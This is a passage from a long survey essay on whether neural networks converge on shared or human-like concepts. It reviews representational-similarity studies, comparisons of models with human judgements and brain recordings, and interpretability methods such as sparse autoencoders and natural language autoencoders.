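To test the hypothesis on real networks, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item i, they listed its k nearest neighbours among the pictures and its k nearest neighbours among the captions, with k = 10, and counted the items that were on both lists. The score is the average overlap:

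score = average over i of |N_picture(i) ∩ N_caption(i)| / k

If two of a lighthouse's ten neighbours appear on both lists, the lighthouse scores 0.2. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models, and better vision models were also more similar to the language models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to each other. But the similarity score between language and vision models only reached 0.16 out of 1, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average. This is about 16 times what chance would give but still far from a shared representation. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

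The CLIP models scored higher than the other vision models, but they were trained on pictures paired with captions, so some of what they learned came from people's writing. DINOv2 is a fairer test of whether text is necessary because it was trained on pictures alone.

### What survived the re-tests

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why networks can look similar just because they are big. When a representation has many dimensions compared with the number of test items, several standard measures give a positive score even to unrelated networks. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 pairs to compare, so the best score may be high by luck.

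To correct the scores, they shuffle the captions among the pictures, repeat the whole search for the best match, and do this many times. They then count only the amount by which a real score exceeds what shuffled data typically produce. When they applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry.

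*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow, because it compares a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network using the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two models share. This overlap also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capability, but it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. So models seem to relate the same items to each other across the whole collection, but they match much less in how far apart they place them.

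Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise a different problem: 1,024 pictures is a very small collection. If it contains only a few cars, both models will pick the others as a car's neighbours because nothing else is closer. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection didn't make agreement impossible.

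They also found that the score stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at one per hundred items. The original test used about that proportion, so it measured agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues apply the same criticism to the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found.

Results differ on whether agreement between vision and language models is still rising. Koepke and colleagues find that recent language models fall short of the old trend when ability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, though the trend partly continues on tests closer to plain text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. But both find that vision and language models agree much less with each other than with models of their own kind.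 In Koepke and colleagues' tests, longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words.

The gap may have to do with how language models learn. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a theorem about JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and their training pairs link the same states of that world, JEPAs trained on them learn the same representations up to a rotation. The paper suggests this is why language models match vision models only partly, and mostly by getting larger.

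Coarse agreement may matter more than fine agreement to whether models share human concepts, since the concept "car" applies to any make seen from any angle. When Koepke and colleagues averaged all the pictures in each category and compared only the categories, the similarity patterns of the vision and language models correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. This is good evidence that a network can learn something like everyday object categories without reading about them. We can infer little from it about concepts such as "second-hand" or "rude", which don't correspond to any category of picture.

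### Whose world?

Agreement between a network trained on pictures and one trained on text doesn't show that either has found the structure of the world itself, because the agreement could come from constraints they share. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's representations depend on its constraints, and that two systems agree to the extent that their constraints overlap. "Umwelt" is a biologist's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but it can't see red. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, goals and energy supply, and a network's include its data, design and training task.

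On this view, the networks in these experiments agree because nearly all of them have a human Umwelt, the world as humans perceive it. People took the photographs, mostly in places where people live, and chose the categories for labelling them. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes detect. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that collect these data and chose what to measure.

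The hypotheses also imply different kinds of disagreement between networks. If every capable network is approaching a single best representation, the remaining differences should look like errors specific to each network. Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences instead, and Koepke and colleagues' results support them on this point. Six language models from different families ordered the items within a category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and vision models also agreed closely with each other, but the language models' order differed from the vision models' order.

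Huh and colleagues would expect some of this, since they say that two models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information. But agreement did not keep rising as the captions got longer, which suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation.

The Umwelt hypothesis can accommodate almost any result, which is a weakness. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, because echolocation, sight and touch can all detect a solid obstacle. Whenever two systems agree, one can say afterwards that their constraints must have overlapped. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to specify the overlap in advance. Bosch and colleagues suggest training networks under less human-like conditions, for example on smells or echoes, to find out where agreement stops.

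### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Even close agreement between two language models can't show where their concepts came from. Both were trained on much the same human text about the same world, so they would agree whether their concepts came from human abstractions or from the structure of the world itself.

Networks trained without text provide more useful evidence. DINOv2, for example, has something like the category "car", which suggests that people's writing isn't the category's only source. But photographers may have supplied it by choosing what to photograph and putting it in the middle of the frame. The shared-world explanation would be much stronger if a network separated rocks from fish after training on recordings that nobody framed, such as the echoes a drifting sonar device picks up.

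The opposite kind of test uses concepts that depend on the human mind. Another commenter on *The Plan* objects that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" are natural for people because of how human minds are built, and may be less natural for an AI. Jokes share no physical property that a learner could discover by studying them without the audience. The inheritance claim, unlike convergence alone, predicts that models trained on human text will have such concepts anyway, because what people find funny affects what they write next.

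Colour is a partial example of a concept that models can reach without human text. Which colours look alike to people depends on the human eye as well as on light. Huh and colleagues report that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, which looks like inheritance, since these models cannot see. But the researchers got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs, and they count this as evidence for a shared reality. Both readings are possible, because neighbouring points on an object do tend to have similar colours, but the camera has already reduced the light to three channels that suit human vision.

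Humour is further removed from physics, so it makes a cleaner test, but any observer who wants to predict how an audience will react still needs to know what makes it laugh. Humour might be a natural latent of human behaviour, since one could partly infer what a group finds funny by observing either half of it. A text-trained model with a good concept of humour would therefore show that it had learned from people, but not that human text was necessary for learning the concept.

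Comparing the text model with a model trained on video of audiences, without any speech or writing, would help show how much of the concept depends on human writing. If the video model could also tell a joke from an accident, observing people would be enough to learn at least part of the concept. If only the text model could, the writing may have contributed something that watching people did not, or the video model may have failed because video is harder to learn from.

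## How closely do models' concepts match people's when measured?

To find out whether a model has people's concept of humour, or of a chair, researchers have to compare it with people directly, because two networks could agree with each other and still both differ from people. They give models the tests that psychologists already use on people, or compare a model's activity with human judgements and brain recordings. How well models match people depends a lot on which concepts researchers test and how they test them.

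### Three items, two measurements

In an odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one that belongs least. Given an orange, a banana and a basketball, most would probably pick the basketball, which counts as evidence that they see the orange and banana as alike. Someone thinking about shape might pick the banana instead. One choice is weak evidence, but the same pair appears again with other third items. The share of cases in which people keep the pair together measures how similar they find the two items.

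*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) used all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 German nouns. Each pair of nouns appears with 38 third words. If people kept "body" and "face" together in 19 of those triplets, the pair's similarity would be 0.5. Participants didn't have to explain their choices or give numerical ratings.

A model can take the test by answering a written question. Researchers can also calculate its choice from its representations, by treating the two closest items as the pair and the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would agree with a person a third of the time.

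Representational similarity analysis compares whole tables of distances. Here are some invented distances for the three items.

| | people | model A | model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange and banana | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| orange and basketball | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| banana and basketball | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Model A's distances are on a different scale from people's, but they come in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Model B swaps the last two pairs, which lowers the correlation to 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean the two orders are unrelated. With only three pairs, a random order would match people's one time in six, so researchers use many more items, such as forty nouns, which make 780 pairs.

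This method uses only distances, so it can compare a person with a network that has thousands of neurons. For the same reason, networks with different internal parts can get the same score. Suppose a network stores two numbers for each item. The first is 2 for fruit and 0 for anything else, and the second is 1 for round things and 0 for anything else. An orange is then (2, 1), a banana (2, 0) and a basketball (0, 1), so the distances between them match model A's. Suppose a second network stores the sum and the difference of those numbers, each divided by √2. Its distances are the same as the first network's, but neither of its numbers stands for "fruit".

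So a high score supports human-like grouping (strength 2 of the inheritance claim) but not separable parts (strength 3). Several of the studies below build their tables of distances from ratings or choices that the model writes, rather than from the model's internals, so good agreement in those studies shows only that the model can report what people find similar.

### Everyday objects

The closest matches reported are for objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with LLaMA3-70B, an open Meta model trained only to predict text. They used THINGS, a database of photographs and human judgements covering 1,854 kinds of object.

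A single word can name more than one concept, as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. So researchers gave the model descriptions and had it supply the word, like a dictionary in reverse. The prompt contained examples of descriptions followed by their words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". The model supplied exactly the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

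They also tested whether the model was just copying. When the only example paired the description being tested with a meaningless label, the model repeated that label. As they added correct examples about other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word, even though the misleading example was still in the prompt.

The researchers then compared the distances between the model's representations of the descriptions with human judgements. On SimLex-999, a standard set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the rank correlation was 0.78. It was 0.46 for FastText, an older program that gives each word one fixed vector. FastText tends to treat associated words as similar, such as "coffee" and "cup", which often appear together but refer to things that aren't much alike.

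Odd-one-out choices were harder. LLaMA3-70B agreed with people on 52% of triplets, compared with 43% for FastText. People don't fully agree with each other, so the researchers estimate that no method could exceed about 68%. LLaMA3-70B's score is a little over halfway between random guessing and that ceiling. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. People saw photographs while the model had only descriptions, so some of the gap may come from the test rather than the model's concepts.

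The same representations did much better at sorting objects into broad categories such as animals and food. The researchers averaged the representations in each category and assigned every object to the category with the nearest average, which matched the human category 91% of the time. This is an easier test than odd-one-out, because a model can place an orange among the foods and still be wrong about which foods the orange most resembles.

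People can also rank objects within a category, such as animals by speed or size. Ningyu Xu and colleagues predicted such rankings from the model's representations for 52 combinations of category and property. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and the weakest result was for the age of clothing.

These activations come from a model with no training on human judgements, so they are good evidence that predicting text can produce human-like groupings of objects. But Ningyu Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text. They obtained them by asking for one concept at a time in a special format, so it is unclear whether the model computes with the concepts as people do (strength 4).

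The score also depends on where in the network researchers look. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) looks for "expert neurons", whose activity distinguishes sentences about a concept from other sentences. It measures the similarity of two concepts as the fraction of their expert neurons that they share. For example, if "cat" and "dog" have 100 expert neurons each and 60 in common, they have 140 different neurons between them and a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43.

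For a model with 12 billion parameters, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of 1,000 word pairs, close to the 0.84 agreement between people. When the researchers instead fed in single words and compared the last-layer vectors, the correlation was no higher than 0.25 for any model they tested. A low score may therefore result from measuring the wrong thing rather than from the model lacking the human grouping.

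### Senses, movement and concreteness

Objects are only a small part of what people have concepts of. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied about 4,442 English words, including abstract ones such as "justice". They used two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words on seven general properties, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each concept through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body.

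The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human raters, except for one phrase. When asked how much they experienced a flower by smelling it, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much humans experience it that way instead.

Agreement was strong for most of the general properties and weaker for the senses and actions. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for general properties, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. The six such results for the senses and actions all came from GPT-4.

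A model could do well on each rating separately and still get the relations between words wrong. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles because of how it looks and tastes. So Qihui Xu and colleagues combined the ratings in each group and applied representational similarity analysis. The decline in this analysis was less regular than the paper's summary suggests. For the two OpenAI models, correlations with people were about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general properties, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For the two Google models, correlations were lower for both the senses and actions than for general properties, by about the same amount.

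The models may be weaker on actions because people seldom write about them, just as they seldom mention that grass is green. Concepts of actions may also depend more on having a body, whereas language can teach someone a fair amount about colour. The study can't separate these explanations. The models are from 2023, but the researchers report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

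If missing experience is the problem, training on images should help, but the evidence is mixed. Qihui Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most for properties that people associate with vision. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement, but only 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of GPT-4's training.

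*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) cites Du and colleagues (2025) as evidence that visual training makes models' concepts of objects more human-like. However, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 models' judgments of how similar various objects are. Models trained on images matched people no better than the rest, and slightly worse after adjusting for other differences between models. Few of the 77 had learned from images, though, and judging how much people experience a thing by sight is a different task from judging which things are alike.

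The match between models and people might also come from a simple difference, such as the one between concrete words like "table" and abstract ones like "love". To test this with their 40 nouns, Iaia and colleagues estimated how a word's vector changes with its concreteness, subtracted that part, and compared what was left with people's odd-one-out choices. The correlation fell by 20.6% on average. It fell most for word2vec, by 26%, from 0.53 to about 0.39.

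They conclude that concreteness substantially drives the match, and it did matter more than word length, frequency or spelling. But about four fifths of the correlation remained after they subtracted its effect, so most of the match must have another source, or depend on concreteness in a way that subtraction can't remove. They also deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract nouns, which favoured their conclusion. They used word2vec, FastText and the vectors that two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, assign to words before processing any context. GPT-2's correlation with people was just 0.14 even before the subtraction.

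Qihui Xu and colleagues used a much larger set of words. Their results hardly changed after they controlled for concreteness, and they found no credible overall tendency for models to match people better on concrete words. This is compatible with the German study, because both people and models may separate concrete words from abstract ones, which would raise the similarity score even if the models were no better at rating the concrete ones.

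### Asking for ratings and asking what comes to mind

A researcher who asks how strongly "justice" relates to emotion has already mentioned emotion. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares this kind of question with a more open test, in which people or models list whatever properties or situations a word brings to mind. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

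Researchers asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns, and repeated the process ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four groups: senses and actions, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. The models gave many more verbal associations and far fewer inner states and emotions than people did.

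The totals understate the difference, because a model could mention the senses as often as people do but for different words. The researchers therefore calculated the share of each word's answers that fell into each group of properties, and correlated people's shares with each model's across all the words. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, the correlation with people was at most 0.33 for the models, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. The models' answers matched each other considerably better than they matched people's.

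The same models came much closer to people when they rated 751 nouns on 14 properties, including colour, emotion and morality. The best correlation with human ratings was about 0.76, not far below the human ceiling of 0.89. The models evidently have much of the information about how abstract words relate to experience, but when they answer freely, they don't use it the way people do.

The size of this gap is uncertain, partly because the people in the first experiment responded to German words while the models responded to English translations. Chatbots may also have learned to answer a request for properties with something like a dictionary entry, in which case the gap would partly be a difference in style. Using a model to sort the answers does not seem to be a problem, because the average correlation rose by only 0.014 when people re-sorted the answers of three of the models.

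Even if style explains some of the contrast, human-like ratings aren't enough to show that a model has human concepts. Qihui Xu's team found that GPT-4 rates the emotional tone of words about as well as a person does, but the listing task shows that a model can give such ratings and still leave emotion out when nobody asks about it.

### Do larger models match people better?

*Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that "bigger and better models" organise concepts in a more human-like way, across four families of models. Studdiford and colleagues, who studied 77 models, report that parameter count has limited influence on how closely models match people. These findings seem to disagree, but the two studies compared models with different things, and "the influence of size" means something different in each.

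The first of these papers compared models with knowledge bases such as WikiData, which are large collections of facts, such as which things are kinds of which other things. They record what people collectively know, including a lot that no single person knows. A larger model can store more facts, so it's unsurprising that it matches a knowledge base better, but that doesn't mean it will agree better with how an individual judges similarity.

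Studdiford and colleagues used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from 12,340 people looking at THINGS photographs. They chose 128 of the objects, such as "lion" and "banjo", and asked each model about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?". From each model's answers, they built a map in which similar items lie close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the map of human judgements as well as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

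Larger models tended to agree with people more, with a correlation of 0.45 between parameter count and agreement. But size explained nothing further once the researchers analyzed all the models' characteristics together. The best predictor of agreement was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The width of the network's layers also helped predict it.

However, parameter count mostly follows from a network's width and number of layers, so it gives little extra information once those are known. The researchers found only low to moderate overlap between these measures, so their finding that size adds nothing once width is known isn't simply an artefact. But a larger version of the same model could still be more human-like.

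The effect of instruction tuning is also hard to interpret, because the models had to answer written questions. A model without the tuning might group lions and banjos as people do but answer badly because it doesn't treat the text as a question. Studdiford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between agreement with people and scores on an instruction-following test, so some of the benefit may come from following the questions' instructions better.

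Fedzechkina's team made a cleaner comparison, because the three models it tested came from the same family and were trained on the same text in the same order. Here are the main results on size side by side.

| Study | What it compares models with | Models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | ratings of 1,000 word pairs | three, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters | correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.77 and 0.79 |
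| Studdiford and colleagues | odd-one-out choices for 128 objects | 77, from 100 million to 42 billion parameters | correlation of 0.45, but no separate effect |
| Chlapanis and colleagues, ratings | ratings of 751 nouns | 21 | larger models agree better |
| Chlapanis and colleagues, listing | properties people list for abstract nouns | 21 | no reliable effect |
| Hong and colleagues | ratings of 766 words from stories | five, in order of estimated size | larger models agree better, except on emotion and animacy |

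Size seems to help most when models are small. In Fedzechkina's comparison, going from 70 million to 1 billion parameters raised the correlation by 0.07, and a further twelvefold increase raised it by only 0.02. Little further improvement was possible, since people agree with each other at only 0.84. The free-listing results fit least well with the view that scale will bring models closer to people, because there the gap is large and bigger models don't narrow it.

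General ability doesn't reliably predict how closely a model's concepts match people's either. Studdiford and colleagues found that some open models agreed with people about the 128 objects better than GPT-5.4 did, despite having much lower benchmark scores. Even FastText, which can't answer questions, did surprisingly well.

### Predicting brain activity

People and models may say similar things for different reasons, and brain recordings seem to offer a way around this problem. Researchers usually fit a weighted sum of a model's activations to the activity at each location in the brain, then test how well the sum predicts activity they didn't use for fitting.

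Ningyu Xu and colleagues compared LLaMA3-70B's representations of written descriptions with brain scans of people looking at THINGS photographs. The representations predicted activity across much of the visual cortex, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces, places and bodies, and they explained considerably more activity than FastText's word vectors. In the areas that process an image first, a map built from people's similarity judgements explained activity that the model's representations did not, which fits the model's difficulty with colour and texture.

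The researchers take these results as evidence that the representations are biologically plausible. At the least, the model contains much of the information that the brain does. But a weighted sum can recover "fruit" and "round" from their sum and difference, so the two networks in the orange example would predict the brain equally well. Prediction accuracy therefore can't show which network, if either, represents an orange using the same parts as a person does.

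Models' representations can also predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Iaia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Oota and colleagues, who removed simple properties such as word length and speech sounds from the representations. The match with sensory brain regions dropped significantly. Part of a model's score could therefore come from information about when words occur or how long they are.

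Hong and colleagues designed their study to deal with this problem. They recorded the magnetic fields from the brain of one speaker telling eight stories in Mandarin, and then from the brains of 22 people listening to the recordings. Twenty other people and five language models rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten properties, including movement, time, emotion and animacy (how far a word suggests a living thing). The researchers used the ratings to pick out activity in the speaker's brain that varied with the meaning of the words, and tested whether it predicted activity in the listeners' brains.

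They controlled for the sound of the speech and compared the real ratings with random numbers that kept the timing of every word. The real ratings predicted the listeners' activity better, so the effect didn't come only from when the words occurred. Overall, the models' ratings predicted this activity about as well as the human ratings did. The two sets of ratings were also about equally good at predicting how well each listener had understood the stories, though with so few listeners the study could have missed a modest difference.

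When the researchers also examined which properties went with which parts of the brain, and when, the pattern for human ratings was distinguishable from every model's. The differences were largest for animacy, emotion and social content. Larger models came closer to the human pattern overall, but not on emotion. Hong and colleagues conclude that predicting brain activity well isn't enough to show that a model represents meaning as people do, and that its properties should also be organised in the same way.

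A model's ratings can help predict brain activity without being closer to people's ratings. For example, all five models' emotion ratings predicted some of the listeners' brain activity that the human ratings did not, even though the models' patterns overlapped least with the human pattern for emotion.

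## Do the parts found inside language models correspond to human concepts?

Two systems can give similar ratings, and even predict brain activity equally well, but be built from different parts. To find out whether a model has a part that represents "bird" (strength 3 of the inheritance claim), researchers have to break its activations into parts. Single neurons are poor candidates because of superposition, so most of this work uses sparse autoencoders to look for directions instead.

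### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run a model on a lot of text and record the activations at one layer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using 500 million tokens. Each activation x was a list of 2,304 numbers.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns x into a list of feature strengths, z₁ to z_m, nearly all of them zero. The decoder contains the dictionary, which has one direction d for each feature, and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

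x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and b is a constant. The dictionary for Gemma had 73,728 directions, 32 times as many as there are numbers in an activation, but only 80 to 320 were active at a time, depending on the version. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the average of this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalizes the use of features, and λ sets how strongly. Many newer versions drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active.

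The autoencoder's loss favours some dictionaries over others, even though no one specifies which concepts it should find. Suppose a model represents "red" as the direction (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), and a text about a red car produces the activation (4, 3). Separate "red" and "car" features reconstruct it exactly with strengths 4 and 3, which gives a penalty of 7λ. A single "red car" feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) also reconstructs it exactly, but with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If red cars appear often enough, the autoencoder may therefore learn a feature for them, even though the model represents "red" and "car" separately.

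### How a feature gets its label

Researchers can't review 73,728 features by hand, so they usually show another language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and use its description of the feature as the label.

Researchers then score the label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly used a test called fuzzing. Software marks some words in each passage. In some passages the marked words activated the feature, and in others they did not. A language model then judges from the label alone which markings are correct. If the label is "small birds", it should accept a mark around "wren" and reject one around "engine". The score is the probability that a correct marking gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

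A good score means that the label predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature for anything.

### Features shared across languages and drawings

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer model into about 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to other small models. In 2024, Anthropic extended it to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text.

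In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported features that respond to eyes in prose, in ASCII art (pictures typed with ordinary characters) and in SVG code, which describes a picture as a list of shapes. An ASCII face might have two letter o's for eyes, and an SVG face might have two circles. Neither resembles the word "eye", and the same circles could be wheels in a different drawing, so these features can't just be detecting particular tokens.

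Features like these come close to what Beckmann and Queloz mean by sensitivity, since they respond to the same thing even when it is described very differently. The evidence for their specificity is less conclusive, because researchers label a feature by its strongest activations, and it may also respond weakly to things the label doesn't cover. Researchers also tend to publish their most striking examples, which provide little evidence about the other features in the dictionary.

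### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts without training a dictionary. They start from the tokens in the model's vocabulary and find, for each one, the direction that makes the model more likely to say it, either immediately or later in the text. To do this, they calculate how a tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ would affect the model's final activations, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

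J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying J_ℓ by the weights that score the vocabulary gives one direction per token. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. Averaging over many prompts separates what generally makes the model likely to produce "spider" from what makes that word likely only in a particular sentence.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the animals or other intermediate concepts produced the expected answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests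 that the "spider" direction didn't just represent the answer "8".

They also found a sign of concepts shared between languages. When they asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the lens. When they replaced these with "long" and "longer", the model's Chinese answer changed from 大 (big) to 长 (long). This is a single example, but it shows a causal effect on the model's answer, whereas a feature that responds to two languages might not affect the model's output in either.

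The researchers then compared the word directions with everything else the model represents about a concept. They took the activation just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" some concept and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. Word directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in what remained. In another test, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the part along the word directions put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, rescaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

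The remaining 93% or so isn't necessarily alien. Gurnee and colleagues compared the word directions with a sparse autoencoder's features and found that few features lined up with the directions, while the rest were mostly about syntax and low-level bookkeeping. Some human concepts, such as "prompt injection", are also missing from the lens because their names take several tokens. The method also can't find concepts that have no name, since it starts from a vocabulary of human words.

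For the concepts the method can find, this is better evidence for strength 3 than a readable feature is. Changing a specific part of the representation produced the answer the researchers had predicted, while changing the rest of it mostly did not.

A model can also carry the same information in more than one form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" inside the model with "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model may use the concept "Spanish" to answer questions about the language and something else to write it. People may be similar, since most fluent speakers follow grammar rules they couldn't state.

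### Turning an activation into text and back

If an activation consists of human concepts, it should be possible to describe it in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic test this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by replacing the autoencoder's list of feature strengths with a passage of text. One copy of the model describes an activation in at most about 500 tokens, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two copies are trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

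The researchers report the share of the variance that survives the round trip:

share = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

After initial training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, the share was about 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training it was 0.6 to 0.8, for one middle-to-late layer of each model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate project using the open model Qwen, got 0.70. These shares make the reconstructions sound more accurate than they are because they are based on squared errors. At a share of 0.7, the reconstruction is typically about 0.55 times (√0.3) as far from the true activation as the mean would be.

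A fairly short English description captures most of the variation in the activations at that layer. This matters for the inheritance claim because such a description should capture less if the activations consist mostly of distinctions people can't express.

Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the share only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. This is evidence that the two copies were not relying on a private code, in which the order of the points or an odd choice of words stood for something a reader would never notice.

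Copying is a more serious problem. The text a model has read fully determines its activations, and the second copy starts out with the same early layers that computed them. So a description that quoted the entire input could allow a near-perfect reconstruction, however strange the model's concepts were. The descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input, though they can't quote all of it because the researchers trained on passages too long to fit. Even so, a high share shows only that words can specify the activation, not that its parts correspond to those words.

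The unexplained 20–40% of the variance doesn't measure how much of the activation is non-human either. The explained share was still growing with training, and a longer description might have captured more. Variance is also a poor guide to importance, since the part of the activation along the word directions is small but influential.

The descriptions are often wrong. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that statements about the general theme are more reliable than statements about details. They also find that deleting true statements harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though not consistently.

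Editing a description can still change what the model does. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines made little sense.

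This might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another of their experiments is more informative. A user asks for an odd number, but the model's instructions say that even numbers earn a reward, and the model usually gives an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activation. The edit never named the answer and worked through what the reward implied. But the setup was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

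### How much the controls take away

Labelled features would be poor evidence of learned concepts if a model that had learned nothing also produced them. Heap's team trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. In the larger models, the feature labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained model but replaced each token's usual representation with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared.

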